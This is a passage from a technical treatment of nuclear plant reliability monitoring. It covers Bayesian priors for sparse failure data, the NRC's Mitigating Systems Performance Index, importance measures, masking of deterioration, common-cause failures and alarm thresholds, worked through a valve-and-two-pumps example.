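With no failures, the first four priors give nearly the same estimate. As failures accumulate, the logistic-Cauchy is the first to follow the data. Kelly and colleagues liken it to a switch, because from the second failure onwards its estimate rises about as fast as the Jeffreys estimate. The mixture and the logistic-normal give similar estimates up to three failures. After that, the logistic-normal follows the data, while the mixture settles near the value set by its degraded state, a beta distribution with a fairly thin tail. If the pump is much worse than the analyst's idea of "degraded", the mixture also underestimates the failure probability.

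The size of the priors' tails explains these differences. A record of 25 failures in 50 demands is about 10^60 times more probable if p is 0.5 than if p is 0.001. On the log-odds scale, the prior density at p = 0.5 is lower than at its peak by a factor of about 15 for the logistic-Cauchy prior, about 40 million for the logistic-normal prior, and about 10^148 for the constrained prior. The data easily outweigh the first two factors but not the third, so even this record can't move the estimate to 0.5 under the constrained prior.

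### What the heavier tails cost

The constrained prior needs only its mean, while the mixture needs five numbers: two for each state and the probability of being degraded. A spreadsheet can handle the arithmetic, but someone has to decide what "degraded" means and how often it happens. The NRC found the mixture a promising way to reduce false indications but didn't adopt it, partly because most of the available data had not been collected with these questions in mind and experts would have had to agree on the answers for every type of component.

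The logistic-normal and logistic-Cauchy priors each have two parameters, which Kelly and colleagues derived from the constrained prior without new data. They chose the logistic-normal's parameters to match the constrained prior's mean and 95th percentile. For the logistic-Cauchy, they set the centre and scale to the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds under the constrained prior. Updating either prior takes numerical integration, which is no longer much of an obstacle.

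With the parameters Kelly and colleagues give, the logistic-Cauchy prior puts about 8% of its probability on values of p above 0.5. Few engineers would accept an 8% chance that an ordinary pump fails more often than it starts. That 8% also raises the prior's mean to about 0.09 instead of 0.001, although Kelly and colleagues state that all their priors except the Jeffreys have the same mean.

The logistic-Cauchy estimate also reacts strongly to a single failure, which even a normal A has in about one period in twenty. One failure makes this estimate about twelve times as high as it would be after a period with no failures, while the logistic-normal estimate becomes only about four times as high. Two or more failures are stronger evidence that something is wrong, because a normal A would have them in only about one period in 840. For a component like A, the logistic-normal therefore seems the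 best compromise unless the analyst can defend the mixture's extra numbers.

### Choosing a prior and reporting the result

*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) lists three approaches to a record without failures. Analysts can give a pessimistic estimate from a confidence limit or a noninformative prior, bring in data from similar equipment, or use a constrained prior when they have only generic or summary data. The choice depends on what the analyst knows and what the estimate is for.

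If no believable average exists, the exact bound and a Jeffreys prior are a reasonable start, provided readers understand that the Jeffreys mean after a record with no failures comes from the prior. Analysts who can defend only a few beliefs about p can instead look for the worst prior compatible with those beliefs. A constrained prior suits equipment from a well-studied class if there is no reason to think the equipment has changed, but detecting deterioration requires a prior with a heavier tail.

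Reporting only the upper bound to avoid the choice is not always cautious, as a case from Winkler and colleagues shows. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but the record contained no false positives.

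The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.00023. Using that bound as the estimate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a rate of zero would make it certain. A prior based on medical advice gave a mean false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of illness. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it gave the lowest chance of illness of the three because overstating the false-positive rate understates the probability of disease.

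If the baseline were set cautiously at A's upper bound of 0.058, a fiftyfold deterioration would likewise go unnoticed. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole posterior distribution, so that others can take from it whatever their calculations need. Calculating the accident frequency of the worked system requires A's posterior mean, because the frequency is a linear function of A's failure probability.

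A usable report gives the raw counts and how the analyst counted them, the exact interval, and the posterior under at least two priors, with their parameters and the source of any fixed mean. The choice of prior matters only if the priors lead to different decisions, in which case the analyst has to defend the choice or collect more data. For A after one failure, the entry could read: "1 failure in 50 test demands at normal pressure; one-sided 95% upper bound 0.091; posterior mean 0.029 with a Jeffreys prior and 0.0027 with a constrained prior whose mean, 0.001, is the industry average." A reader who distrusts the industry average can redo the calculation from the counts.

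## Weighting failures by their effect on risk

An estimate of a component's failure probability doesn't show how much a failure would matter. In the worked system, the two pumps should produce 95% of the failures in an observation period (1.0 of the expected 1.05), but they account for only 9% of the accident frequency. Valve A accounts for the rest, and a regulator who only counted failures would learn very little about it. To account for this, the MSPI multiplies each component's change from its baseline by the component's Birnbaum importance and adds up the products.

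### The indicators that the MSPI replaced

The NRC used to track four safety systems at each plant by their *unavailability*, the fraction of time that equipment was out of service. These indicators did not directly measure *unreliability*, the chance that equipment fails when it is needed. When a test revealed a failure, the plant assumed that the equipment had been broken for half the test interval and counted those hours as time out of service. The NRC found that this substitute for measuring unreliability tended to overstate the risk.

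One example is the steam-driven pump at Millstone 2, which failed once in 52 starts. Dube's (2004) comparison of the old and new indicators, in *Ongoing Research Activities*, lists 677.5 such hours for that failure. The old indicator was past its alarm level, while the MSPI was below its own. The old indicator was not obviously wrong, though, because the NRC's separate assessment also rated the failure as significant.

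There were other complaints. Nearly all plants had the same alarm levels, although the country's more than 100 reactors differ widely in design. The failure of a cooling-water pump could be counted again in the systems it cooled. The NRC's definition of unavailability differed from the one in its own maintenance rule and from the industry's, so plant staff had to track the same data in three ways.

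The NRC first explored separate indicators for the unreliability and unavailability of each *train*, one of the parallel lines of equipment in a system. That would have meant many more indicators, and so a higher chance of false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The MSPI therefore combines a system's unreliability and unavailability into a single number. It covers six systems but treats two cooling-water systems as one, so each reactor has five indices, and the 20 reactors in the NRC's trial had 100 in total.

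### The formula

MSPI = Σ Bⱼ × (current URⱼ − baseline URⱼ) + Σ Bₜ × (current UAₜ − baseline UAₜ)

The first sum covers the monitored components j, such as pumps, valves and diesel generators. The second covers the trains t.

- B is the Birnbaum importance of the component or train, in core damage events per year, from the plant's own risk model.
- UR is unreliability. It equals the probability of failing on demand plus, for equipment that must keep running, the hourly failure rate times the hours it must run in an accident. The current value is the posterior mean from the latest 12 quarters, with a constrained noninformative prior. The baseline is the industry average, which is also the prior's mean.
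- UA is unavailability. The current value is the observed fraction over 12 quarters. The baseline adds the plant's own planned outages from 1999 to 2001 to an industry average for unplanned ones.

The result approximates the change in core damage frequency, and it is negative when equipment performs better than its baseline. It covers only accidents that begin at full power, and it excludes floods, external events such as earthquakes, and failures of passive parts such as pipes.

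Plants calculate the weights from Fussell-Vesely importance:

B = F × (Fussell-Vesely importance) / q

For A, 0.0000011 × 0.91 / 0.001 gives 0.001 a year, the same value as before. The q in this formula must be the value used in the risk model to calculate the Fussell-Vesely figure. Dividing by a newer estimate of 0.002 would wrongly halve A's weight. The current and baseline values can come from other data, because a component's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own failure probability.

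Once a plant has the weights, it can update the index in a spreadsheet without rerunning the risk model. But the formula is a straight-line approximation, which becomes inaccurate when several components change together.

Downtime carries the same weight as failures. If A is out of service for an extra 0.1% of the time, or about 26 hours in three years, the index rises by 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth a year, which is the first alarm level. B would have to be out of service for an extra 10% of the time, or about 110 days in three years, to raise the index as much. Extra maintenance can't reduce A's failure probability by more than 0.001, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than 26 hours of downtime in three years.

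### One failure of A, or eleven of B

Because the baseline is also the prior's mean, the change in a component's estimate has a simple form:

Change in the estimate = (failures − expected failures) / (a + b + n)

Here a and b are the prior's parameters and n is the number of demands. For A, a + b is about 498.5, so one failure in 50 demands raises the estimate by (1 − 0.05)/548.5, or 0.0017. Multiplying this increase by A's weight of 0.001 a year gives 1.7 millionths a year, well above the alarm level. For B, whose prior mean is 0.01, a + b is about 48. One failure raises B's estimate by 0.0051, three times the increase for A, but B's weight is a hundred times smaller.

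| Failures in 50 demands | Estimate for A | A's addition to the index (millionths a year) | Estimate for B | B's addition to the index (millionths a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00091 | −0.09 | 0.0049 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | 1.7 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0046 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 18 | 0.107 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.021 | 20 | 0.117 | 1.07 |

B reaches the alarm level only at its eleventh failure. A normal pump would fail that often in about one period in 400 billion, so anyone reading the log would have known much earlier that the pump was broken. The prior accounts for part of the delay, since six failures would be enough if the index used the observed fraction instead. The rest comes from B's low weight.

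The prior also restrains the index for A. With the observed fraction, A's single failure would add 19 millionths a year instead of 1.7.

In practice, the NRC pools the records of similar components. It would give B and C a joint record of 100 demands with one expected failure and apply the resulting change to both pumps. Nine failures between them would then reach the alarm level.

### Why one failure can be too much

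The regulator calls an index *invalid* if a single failure above baseline pushes it over its alarm level. The example system's index is invalid because of A, and chance failures of a normal A would cause a false alarm in about one period in twenty.

The NRC traces this oversensitivity to a large change in the estimate, a high importance (Fussell-Vesely importance divided by q) and a high total risk. The index multiplies these three factors together, so reducing any one of them would help:

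- **Change in the estimate:** with slightly more than 500 demands per period instead of 50, one failure above the expected number would change A's estimate by less than 0.001, which keeps the index below the alarm level.
- **Importance:** a second valve in parallel with A would greatly reduce A's weight, because A's failure alone would no longer defeat the system.
- **Total risk:** if the dangerous event occurred once in 2,000 years instead of 1,000, one failure of A would add only 0.87 millionths a year, although A's share of the risk would still be 0.91.

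Importance and total risk are not really separate causes of the index's oversensitivity, though. If an unrelated kind of accident made the total risk ten times as high, A's share would fall to a tenth of its former value and A's weight would stay the same. A high total risk makes the index oversensitive only if that risk comes from accidents that the component helps to prevent.

The NRC considered changing how it made the estimates. It expected pooling to reduce the effect of each failure by adding demands, but acknowledged that this would not be enough for a small group of very important components. The formula also suggests that pooling weakens the effect of a failure only if the failed component is more important than the group's average, because the pooled change applies to every component in the group. For B and C, which are equally important, pooling lowers the number of failures needed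 from 11 to nine. The NRC also tried using a percentile of the posterior distribution instead of its mean, but this made insensitive indices even less sensitive. It eventually proposed capping the contribution of the most significant failure.

In the trial, 17% of systems had at least one failure mode that could make the index invalid, or 24% when the weights included common-cause failures. The problem was closely related to high Birnbaum importance, which varied widely even within one plant. The auxiliary feedwater system supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply is lost. At Braidwood 1, one extra failure of this system's electric pump to start would add 2.3 millionths a year to the index. One extra failure of an air-operated valve in the plant's high-pressure injection system would add about 0.001 millionths, so it would take more than 900 extra such failures to reach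 the alarm level.

At the end of 2002, three of the 100 indices were above the alarm level when calculated with the plants' own weights. For one of the three, at Palo Verde 2, Dube lists a single failure, a pump that did not start.

### Why redundancy makes an index insensitive

An *insensitive* index stays below its alarm level even after an unusually large number of failures. The NRC originally called a system's index insensitive if every component in the system would need more than 20 failures to raise an alarm, though it conceded that any such number is subjective. About 11% of the systems met this test. A later definition compared the number of failures needed with a statistical limit based on the expected number of failures. Under that definition, 33% of systems were insensitive, or 20% when the weights included common-cause failures.

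Redundancy makes the weighting insensitive to failures because each extra back-up reduces the weight of the others. Suppose the system in the worked example had a third pump like B and C, and any one of the three were enough. B's weight would then be 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1 millionths a year. Even if B failed on all 50 demands, it could add at most a tenth of the alarm level.

The choice of systems also contributed, because the NRC monitors the same systems at every plant and some of them matter little at particular plants. The residual heat removal system was the most likely to have an insensitive index, since it generally contributes little to risk when the reactor is at full power.

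A low weight is correct if the pumps fail independently and the problem affects only them. The NRC was unwilling to assume either. A run of failures may come from a problem that also affects other systems, or from a shared cause that could disable all the pumps at once. The NRC therefore recommended including common-cause failures in the weights. In most risk models, the probability of a common-cause failure is roughly proportional to the overall failure probability, so when pumps fail more often, the estimated chance of losing all of them also rises.

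If a tenth of the failures of B and C had a shared cause, it would take three failures between the two pumps, instead of nine, to reach the alarm level. For one failure mode in a highly redundant system in the trial, the number needed fell from more than 30 to five or six.

Including common-cause failures makes the weights larger, which reduces insensitivity but creates more invalid indices. The two groups of systems don't overlap, because one failure mode is enough to make a system's index invalid, whereas a system counts as insensitive only if all its failure modes are. Under the later definition, half the systems were therefore either insensitive or had an invalid index when common-cause failures were excluded, and 44% when they were included. These figures leave out many insensitive components. For example, the system in the worked example would count as invalid because of A, even though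 B could fail ten times without raising an alarm.

### How far the weights depend on the risk model

Each plant takes the weights from its own risk model, so the NRC checked them against its own models. The two sets of models usually gave total core damage frequencies within a factor of two or three of each other, but often gave very different importances for individual components. After the NRC revised its 11 models, which cover the 20 units, the component importances were within a factor of two of each other on average.

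This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The NRC revised its models partly to match the plants', in some cases with changes that its own modelling guidelines don't allow. Some plants changed their figures too. The average is also a geometric mean, so one weight ten times too high and another ten times too low would average out to perfect agreement. At Braidwood, after the revisions, one valve still had 23 times as much weight in the NRC's model as in the plant's, and one pump train had about a hundredth as much.

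For the plants' actual records, the choice of model rarely changed the result. With the revised models, only the heat removal index at Palo Verde 2 fell on different sides of the alarm level, at 3.0 millionths a year with the plant's weights and 0.7 with the NRC's. But 97 of the 100 indices were below the alarm level with the plants' weights, most by a wide margin, so switching to the NRC's weights was unlikely to change many results.

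Dube lists three plants where modelling differences had a large effect. At Braidwood, if the auxiliary feedwater pumps fail, operators can cool the reactor by pumping in water and releasing it through relief valves. The plant's model assumed one of the two valves is enough, while the NRC's guidelines required both. Requiring both makes this back-up less reliable and the feedwater pumps more important. With that one change to the NRC's revised model, the heat removal index at Braidwood 1 rises from 2.6 to 15.7 millionths a year, past the next alarm level of ten. A similar change to the worked system would have an even larger effect. If the system needed both pumps instead of either one, B would reach the alarm level after one failure instead of 11.

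In the Salem plant's model, the frequency of losing service water, which cools other equipment, was about 30 times lower than in the NRC's model. If the dangerous event in the worked system were 30 times rarer, A would need 17 failures in 50 demands, instead of one, to raise an alarm. Models also differ in whether the importance of cooling-water components includes accidents caused by the loss of cooling water. Leaving out these accidents lowered the importance of some components by as much as a factor of ten.

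For Millstone 2, the models' estimates of how often the reactor would lose coolant differed by a factor of 14 for large leaks, three for medium ones and five for small ones. In that test, the NRC changed ten figures at once, so the result did not show which mattered most.

Dube found that differences of a factor of two or three in the failure probabilities of individual components generally mattered less. In the worked system, an error in C's failure probability distorts B's weight and leaves A's almost unchanged, but an error in the frequency of the dangerous event distorts every weight, which may explain Dube's finding.

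Each plant makes some of the modelling choices itself. According to the NRC's *Letter Report* on the quality of the risk models, the number of failures that raises an alarm can differ between two similar plants even if both models are good enough, because one plant might, for example, give more credit to fire-fighting water as a back-up for cooling the reactor. The plants' estimates of the chance that operators fail to depressurise the reactor vary almost a hundredfold. A plant that assumes better back-ups gets lower weights and fewer alarms, so the NRC was most concerned about modelling that artificially lowers a system's importance.

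Parry (2004), in *Recommendations of the MSPI PRA Quality Task Group*, advised the NRC to review the models of plants whose importance measures look like outliers. One warning sign would be a support system, such as cooling water, whose modeled frequency of loss is less than a third of the generic value.

Risk models discard cut sets below a chosen frequency, and a component that appears only in discarded cut sets gets no weight. In the worked system, a cut-off of 0.2 millionths a year would discard {B, C}, which has a frequency of 0.1 millionths. Both pumps could then fail on every demand without changing the index. The task group also recommended a cut-off five or six orders of magnitude below the core damage frequency.

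## How one dominant component hides changes in the others

Even if a risk model keeps every cut set, a large contributor can mask a change in a small one. In the worked system, valve A can contribute so much risk that a deteriorating pump is hard to detect from the total or from rankings based on it. In an index that sums changes across components, the good records of other components can offset the pump's deterioration. Such an index also understates the risk if both pumps get worse together.

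### The total

Doubling B's failure probability raises the accident frequency by 9%, or 0.1 millionths a year, and doubling the failure probabilities of both pumps raises it by 27%. The uncertainty about A can easily hide changes this small. After a single period of 50 demands without a failure, the 95th percentile for A's failure probability under the constrained prior is 0.0035. A could plausibly contribute as much as 3.5 millionths a year, 35 times the increase from doubling B's failure probability.

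### Rankings and screening limits

Plants also use importance measures to sort components into categories. Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a rule for power reactors, a component's category can affect which special requirements apply to it, so a low-ranked component can get less attention.

The limits between categories vary. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), gives an example in which a component ranks high if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. It also ranks high if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 100. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) also uses 0.005 in its guideline for the rule, but under that guideline a component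 needs to exceed the limit on only one of the two measures.

Both measures compare a component with the total risk, so they fall when something else gets worse. The table shows B's importance for different failure probabilities of A. The highest probability for A, 0.03, is about the failure probability of a station blackout generator.

| A's failure probability | Accident frequency (millionths a year) | B's Fussell-Vesely | B's risk achievement worth | B's Birnbaum (per year) |
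|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0099 | 1.98 | 0.00001 |
| 0.03 | 30.1 | 0.003 | 1.3 | 0.00001 |

In every row, losing B would add 9.9 millionths a year to the accident frequency. But if a component must exceed both thresholds, 0.005 and 2, to rank as high, B drops out of the high category once A's failure probability reaches about 0.01. If exceeding either threshold is enough, B drops out at about 0.02. The plant with the worse valve therefore seems to have less reason to look after its pumps. Replacing the valve would make B important again, perhaps after the plant had relaxed its requirements for B.

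With A at 0.03, losing either pump raises the risk by a factor of only 1.3, but losing both would raise it by a factor of 33. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, point out that there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group. Some common importance measures therefore don't realistically represent how the total risk responds when failure probabilities change. ACRS raises the same concern about groups, and adds that nobody knows how the chosen limits relate to core damage frequency.

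NEI deals with part of this problem by giving common-cause events their own limit, a risk achievement worth of 20. The two pumps, at 33, would exceed it. The limit works only if the risk model contains a common-cause event for the pumps, so NEI tells analysts to consider adding one where it is missing.

### Cautious estimates of other hazards

A plant's total risk also includes the risk from fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that analysts must add up these contributions to check a plant against an overall safety goal. But some estimates are best guesses and others are deliberately pessimistic. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) links conservative bias to less refined models that group information together.

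Suppose a strong earthquake strikes the worked system once in 50,000 years. A cautious analyst assumes that it always destroys the tank supplying the cooling water, which adds 20 millionths a year to the accident frequency. A more careful study finds that the tank survives nine times out of ten, which reduces the addition to about 2 millionths a year.

With the careful estimate, B has a Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.03 and a risk achievement worth of about 4, both above the limits. With the cautious estimate, these fall to 0.0047 and 1.5, both below the limits. The cautious estimate therefore overstates the total risk but makes the pump look less important than it is. NRC guidance on uncertainty warns that such bounding analyses can affect how a plant's results compare with the acceptance guidelines, but the effect on rankings is easier to overlook because the total still looks cautious.

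NEI has plants screen each component separately for internal events, fire, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown. B's values for internal events would then stay at 0.09 and 10, however pessimistic the earthquake model was. Separate screening identifies every component that the same limits would identify from the total risk, because a component's Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth for the total are averages of its values for the separate hazards, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

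But separate screening doesn't help if the dominant component belongs to the same hazard, as A does. It also can't correct for a pessimistic assumption within a hazard. If analysts assume that every strong earthquake destroys the tank, the pumps make no difference in the earthquake model, and all their importance measures there show them as unimportant. Even B's Birnbaum importance would be about 2% too low in this example.

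### Good records that cancel bad ones

The MSPI avoids relative rankings by using Birnbaum weights, but it adds up changes that can have opposite signs. Suppose B fails twice in 50 demands while A and C have no failures:

Index = 0.15 (B) − 0.09 (A) − 0.05 (C) = 0.01 millionths a year

The result is a hundredth of the alarm level and almost exactly what a normal system would show. A's clean record offsets more than half of B's failures, but it is hardly evidence that A has improved, because A would usually have a clean record even if it had become ten times worse.

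If the plant pools the pumps' records, the index rises to 0.04 millionths. Two failures of pump B would also look the same in the pooled records as one failure of each pump.

This happened in the NRC trial at the Hope Creek plant, which by the end of 2002 had recorded six diesel failures in three years, four while running and two while starting. Its emergency power index was still −0.19 millionths a year, which is better than the baseline. Availability better than the baseline had contributed −0.49, more than cancelling the +0.30 from everything else. One of the plant's diesels had the suspiciously high baseline for downtime described earlier, so some of that availability advantage may not have been real.

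The index can also rise without any new failures, when a component that was offsetting earlier ones gets worse. Three valve failures in Hope Creek's high-pressure injection system contributed about 0.84 to its index in both mid-2001 and the third quarter of 2002. In mid-2001, good availability contributed −0.28, which kept the index at 0.56. In the third quarter of 2002, availability contributed +0.21, and the index rose to 1.05, just over the alarm level. It fell back below that level the next quarter.

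### When both pumps get worse

The MSPI also multiplies each component's change by a weight that assumes the other components are at their baseline. If C gets worse, B's weight should rise, but the index keeps the old one. For changes ΔB and ΔC in the pumps' failure probabilities, the change in accident frequency is

0.001 × (0.01 × ΔB + 0.01 × ΔC + ΔB × ΔC)

The index includes the first two terms but leaves out the product. The NRC calls the resulting error the *cohort effect*. The error is small when the changes are small, but as they increase, the product soon becomes larger than the other terms.

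| Failure probability of each pump | Change according to the index (millionths a year) | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.033 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.06 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.9 |

When the index reaches its first alarm level, the true change is already 3.5 times that level. When the pumps are ten times worse than normal, the index has barely passed the first alarm level, but the true change has almost reached the second alarm level of ten.

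The worked system is an extreme case because its pumps matter only in combination. In a reactor model, a pump also appears in many cut sets without its partner, and the index estimates those correctly. The NRC tried several changes in its own models to see how much this reduces the error. For a steam-driven pump with no twin, the index was exact. For a group of three diesels, the error was minor near the first alarm level but significant near the second. In several tests with tenfold increases, the index understated the change by about half.

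The errors were larger when the diesels failed to start more often and also spent more time in maintenance. That plant often needed two of its three diesels, so many of its leading cut sets combined one diesel under maintenance with another that failed to start. A heat removal system at another reactor behaved similarly. Failures to start had to become six times as likely before they raised core damage frequency by one millionth a year, and only 28 of the 585 cut sets with such a failure contained two. When maintenance downtime also rose, the interaction was significant, and the index could stay below the alarm level when the full model would have crossed it. The NRC considered the range of conditions in which this could happen to be narrow.

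Large changes were uncommon in the trial but not negligible. Of 243 groups of components, 17 had an estimated unreliability more than twice the baseline, including three with more than three times the baseline. Because the prior pulls these estimates towards the baseline, some of the actual changes may have been larger than estimated.

### Correcting the straight line

Adding the missing product makes the formula exact for the two pumps. In the NRC's test, this second-order formula was also very accurate for a plant with three diesels. At a plant with four, some error remained because some cut sets contained more than two failures to start.

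If both pumps have got worse, the corrected formula gives a much earlier warning. With pooled records, it would reach the alarm level after five failures between the two pumps instead of nine. But if only one pump has got worse, using the corrected formula with pooled records overstates the increase. If B's failure probability rises to 0.1 and C's stays at 0.01, the true increase is 0.9 millionths a year. Pooled data would put both pumps at about 0.055, so the corrected formula would give 2.9 millionths, while the original index would give the correct 0.9. Analysts therefore need to know which pump failed before they add the correction.

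In 1998, Bill Vesely, one of the two people Fussell-Vesely importance is named after, published "supplemental viewpoints" on the paper by Cheok and colleagues. When the NRC asked for comments on the MSPI in 2004, he argued for stating how large a change the straight-line formula could handle and adding higher-order terms for larger changes. The NRC wrote its analysis of the cohort effect in response. It agreed that the extra terms would help, but kept the simpler formula because calculating those terms would take many runs of the risk models.

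Instead, the NRC suggested running the full model when several failure probabilities have more than doubled or when the index is well above its first alarm level. The condition on failure probabilities is essential. With both pumps at 0.033, the true change would reach the alarm level while the index was still below half that level, so a rule based on the index alone would not trigger the check. The NRC argues that the index only has to direct inspectors' attention. That is reasonable for small changes, but inspectors may never notice a masked change.

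Vesely also asked for uncertainty bounds on the index. Cheok and colleagues had noted that importance measures usually ignore uncertainty in the failure probabilities, which casts doubt on how robust the conclusions are. The NRC replied that its decision rule uses only the mean, so knowing the spread would not add value. This is consistent with the rule, but leaving out the spread hides how little the data show about A. In the example with two failures of B, the index is 0.01 millionths a year, while the 95th percentile for A alone would add 2.5 millionths a year.

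### Failures with a shared cause

A component's weight can also be too low because it leaves out common-cause failures. Birnbaum's original definition treats components as independent, and Rausand warns that the definition can't be used without modification when components are dependent.

To correct the weights, the NRC adds the Fussell-Vesely importance of the common-cause event to that of the individual components. For two pumps, this multiplies each pump's weight by

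(importance of B + importance of C + importance of the shared failure) / (importance of B + importance of C)

If a tenth of the pumps' failures have a shared cause, the multiplier is about six. At real plants, the correction raised the weight by 5% for two containment spray pumps at Millstone 2, by 30% for two diesels at Palo Verde, and by 930% for four diesels at Limerick.

Plant staff at a workshop had difficulty extracting these figures from their risk models, so the NRC also prepared generic multipliers between 1.25 and 5. These are easier to use, but the largest is about half of Limerick's own multiplier of 10.3.

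The larger weights increase the effect of good records as well as bad ones. If neither pump fails in their 100 combined demands, which happens in more than a third of periods, the pumps contribute −0.81 millionths a year to the index instead of −0.13. One failure of A, the dominant valve, contributes +1.7, but the pumps' good record would bring the index down to about 0.9, just below the alarm level, and so mask the failure.

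In three years of trial data, Dube found no case where including common-cause failures would have moved an index across the first alarm level. The NRC's simulations suggested that including them would produce about a third more alarms overall. Neither result rules out offsets like this one in an individual system.

The correction also assumes that the fraction of failures with a shared cause stays the same. If a batch of bad lubricant stops both pumps during the same test, the index counts two ordinary failures, just as it would if they had occurred years apart. The NRC leaves such events to its inspectors. Because shared failures are rare, risk models are more likely to discard the cut sets that contain them, which makes the correction too small.

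### What the remedies still miss

**Absolute measures** remove the distortion in rankings, since B's Birnbaum importance hardly depends on A. The NRC proposed such a measure for deciding which valves to monitor, with a cut-off of one millionth per year. This would reduce the average number of monitored valves per plant from 24 to about 17. Even if every excluded valve failed three times in three years, the NRC estimated that leaving them out would lower the index by only about a tenth of the alarm level at the plant with the most valves. An exchange between the NRC and EPRI about pipes and other passive parts uses a similar approach, with a limit of 0.0001 on the probability of core damage if the part fails.

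But a highly redundant component can have a low Birnbaum importance even if its group is vital. In the three-pump version of the worked system, each pump has an importance of 0.1 millionths a year. If those pumps were valves, the cut-off would exclude all three, although losing all of them would be as bad as losing A. The NRC therefore requires plants to add the common-cause contribution before applying the cut-off. Birnbaum importance also doesn't show whether the component has deteriorated.

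Removing the dominant contributor, A, from the calculation makes the effects of the smaller ones visible. With A's failure probability set to zero, doubling B's doubles the remaining risk. But B's Fussell-Vesely importance becomes 1 and its risk achievement worth becomes 100, which would look alarming to readers who didn't know that the remaining risk is only 0.1 millionths a year. Setting A's failure probability to zero also deletes every cut set that contains A, so a component that matters only after A has failed would appear to have no importance. It is therefore safer to also repeat the calculation with A's failure probability set to 1.

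**Reporting each component separately** keeps good records from offsetting bad ones. In the example, the report would show B's two failures in 50 demands alongside the clean records of A and C. But separate reports produce more false alarms, since at least one of two normal pumps has two or more failures in about 17% of periods. They also don't show how much worse it is for both pumps to deteriorate at once.

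**Joint importance measures** address that last problem. The simplest is the coefficient of the missing product ΔB × ΔC. For the two pumps it is 0.001 a year, the same as A's Birnbaum importance, because losing both pumps is as bad as losing A. A related calculation starts with one component out of service. *Importance measures in risk‐informed decision making* (2011) recommends risk achievement worth, there called the "risk increase factor", for judging such situations. If B is out for maintenance, C's risk achievement worth rises from 10 to 91.

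Checking every combination of components is difficult because there are so many. The trial plants monitored just under 50 components on average, and 50 components form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Checking only the pairs isn't enough. With three redundant pumps, for example, the joint importance of any two is 0.00001 a year, and only the combination of all three reaches 0.001. Joint measures also can't reveal a shared cause that is missing from the risk model.

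*Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which some plants use instead. This analysis looks for combinations of working components that are enough to keep the plant safe. In the worked system, these are valve A with pump B, and valve A with pump C. A plant that wants to preserve both combinations has to look after both pumps, however unreliable the valve is. ACRS agreed that this approach may be good for defence in depth, the practice of keeping several independent layers of protection. But the combinations stay the same when a pump becomes less reliable, so analysts still need the pump's failure record to detect the change.

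## Setting the level that raises an alarm

Anyone who monitors a component's failure record has to decide how many failures should raise an alarm. Requiring more failures reduces false alarms about equipment still at its baseline but increases the chance of missing real deterioration. An analyst can calculate the chance of each error before monitoring starts.

### False alarms and missed deterioration

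Suppose the rule for valve A is to raise an alarm after one failure in 50 demands. If A's failure probability is at its baseline of 0.001 per demand, the chance of a false alarm in one period is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. A plant with 20 such components has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If A's failure probability rises tenfold, to 0.01, the rule has only a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of detecting the change.

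Waiting for a second failure cuts false alarms to 0.12% and detection to 9%. No rule gives rates in between, because with a fixed number of demands, every alarm rule for one component sets its threshold at a whole number of failures. A different prior can change the threshold, but it can't add information to the failure count.

| Demands on A | Failures that raise an alarm | False alarms, A at 0.001 | Detection, A at 0.01 |
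|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.12% | 9% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.7% | 60% |
| 500 | 3 | 1.4% | 88% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.17% | 74% |

For a given number of demands, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, and only more demands reduce both. A would take ten periods to accumulate 500 demands, or 30 years if a period lasts three years, and it is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Testing ten times as often would give 500 demands in one period, but if each of the 450 extra tests put A out of service for three and a half minutes, the downtime alone would bring the MSPI to its first alarm level.

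The pumps are easier to monitor because they fail more often. With 50 demands on B and an alarm after three failures, false alarms occur in 1.4% of periods, and the rule detects a tenfold deterioration 89% of the time. These figures are almost the same as for A with 500 demands.

### The frontstop

Early in the trial of the index, the NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Pilot Verification* (2002) set out criteria for success. A single failure should rarely push an index over the first alarm level, and analysts should be able to establish the rates of false alarms and missed deterioration. The document gave no figure for "rarely".

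A single failure of a component as important as A breaks the first condition, so the NRC staff proposed a cap, which they called the *frontstop*. It limits the contribution of the most significant failure in the three-year record to 0.5 millionths a year. The cap applies only to the first alarm level of one millionth, and only if the failure's uncapped contribution is below ten millionths.

With no failures, the index would be −0.19 millionths a year, because every record would be slightly better than expected. If A fails once and the pumps don't fail, then without the frontstop the index rises by 1.82 to 1.63, which raises an alarm. The frontstop caps the increase at 0.5, so the index is 0.31. A second failure of A would count in full and bring the index to 2.1. That is past the first alarm level, where the cap no longer applies, so the plant would report the uncapped figure of 3.5.

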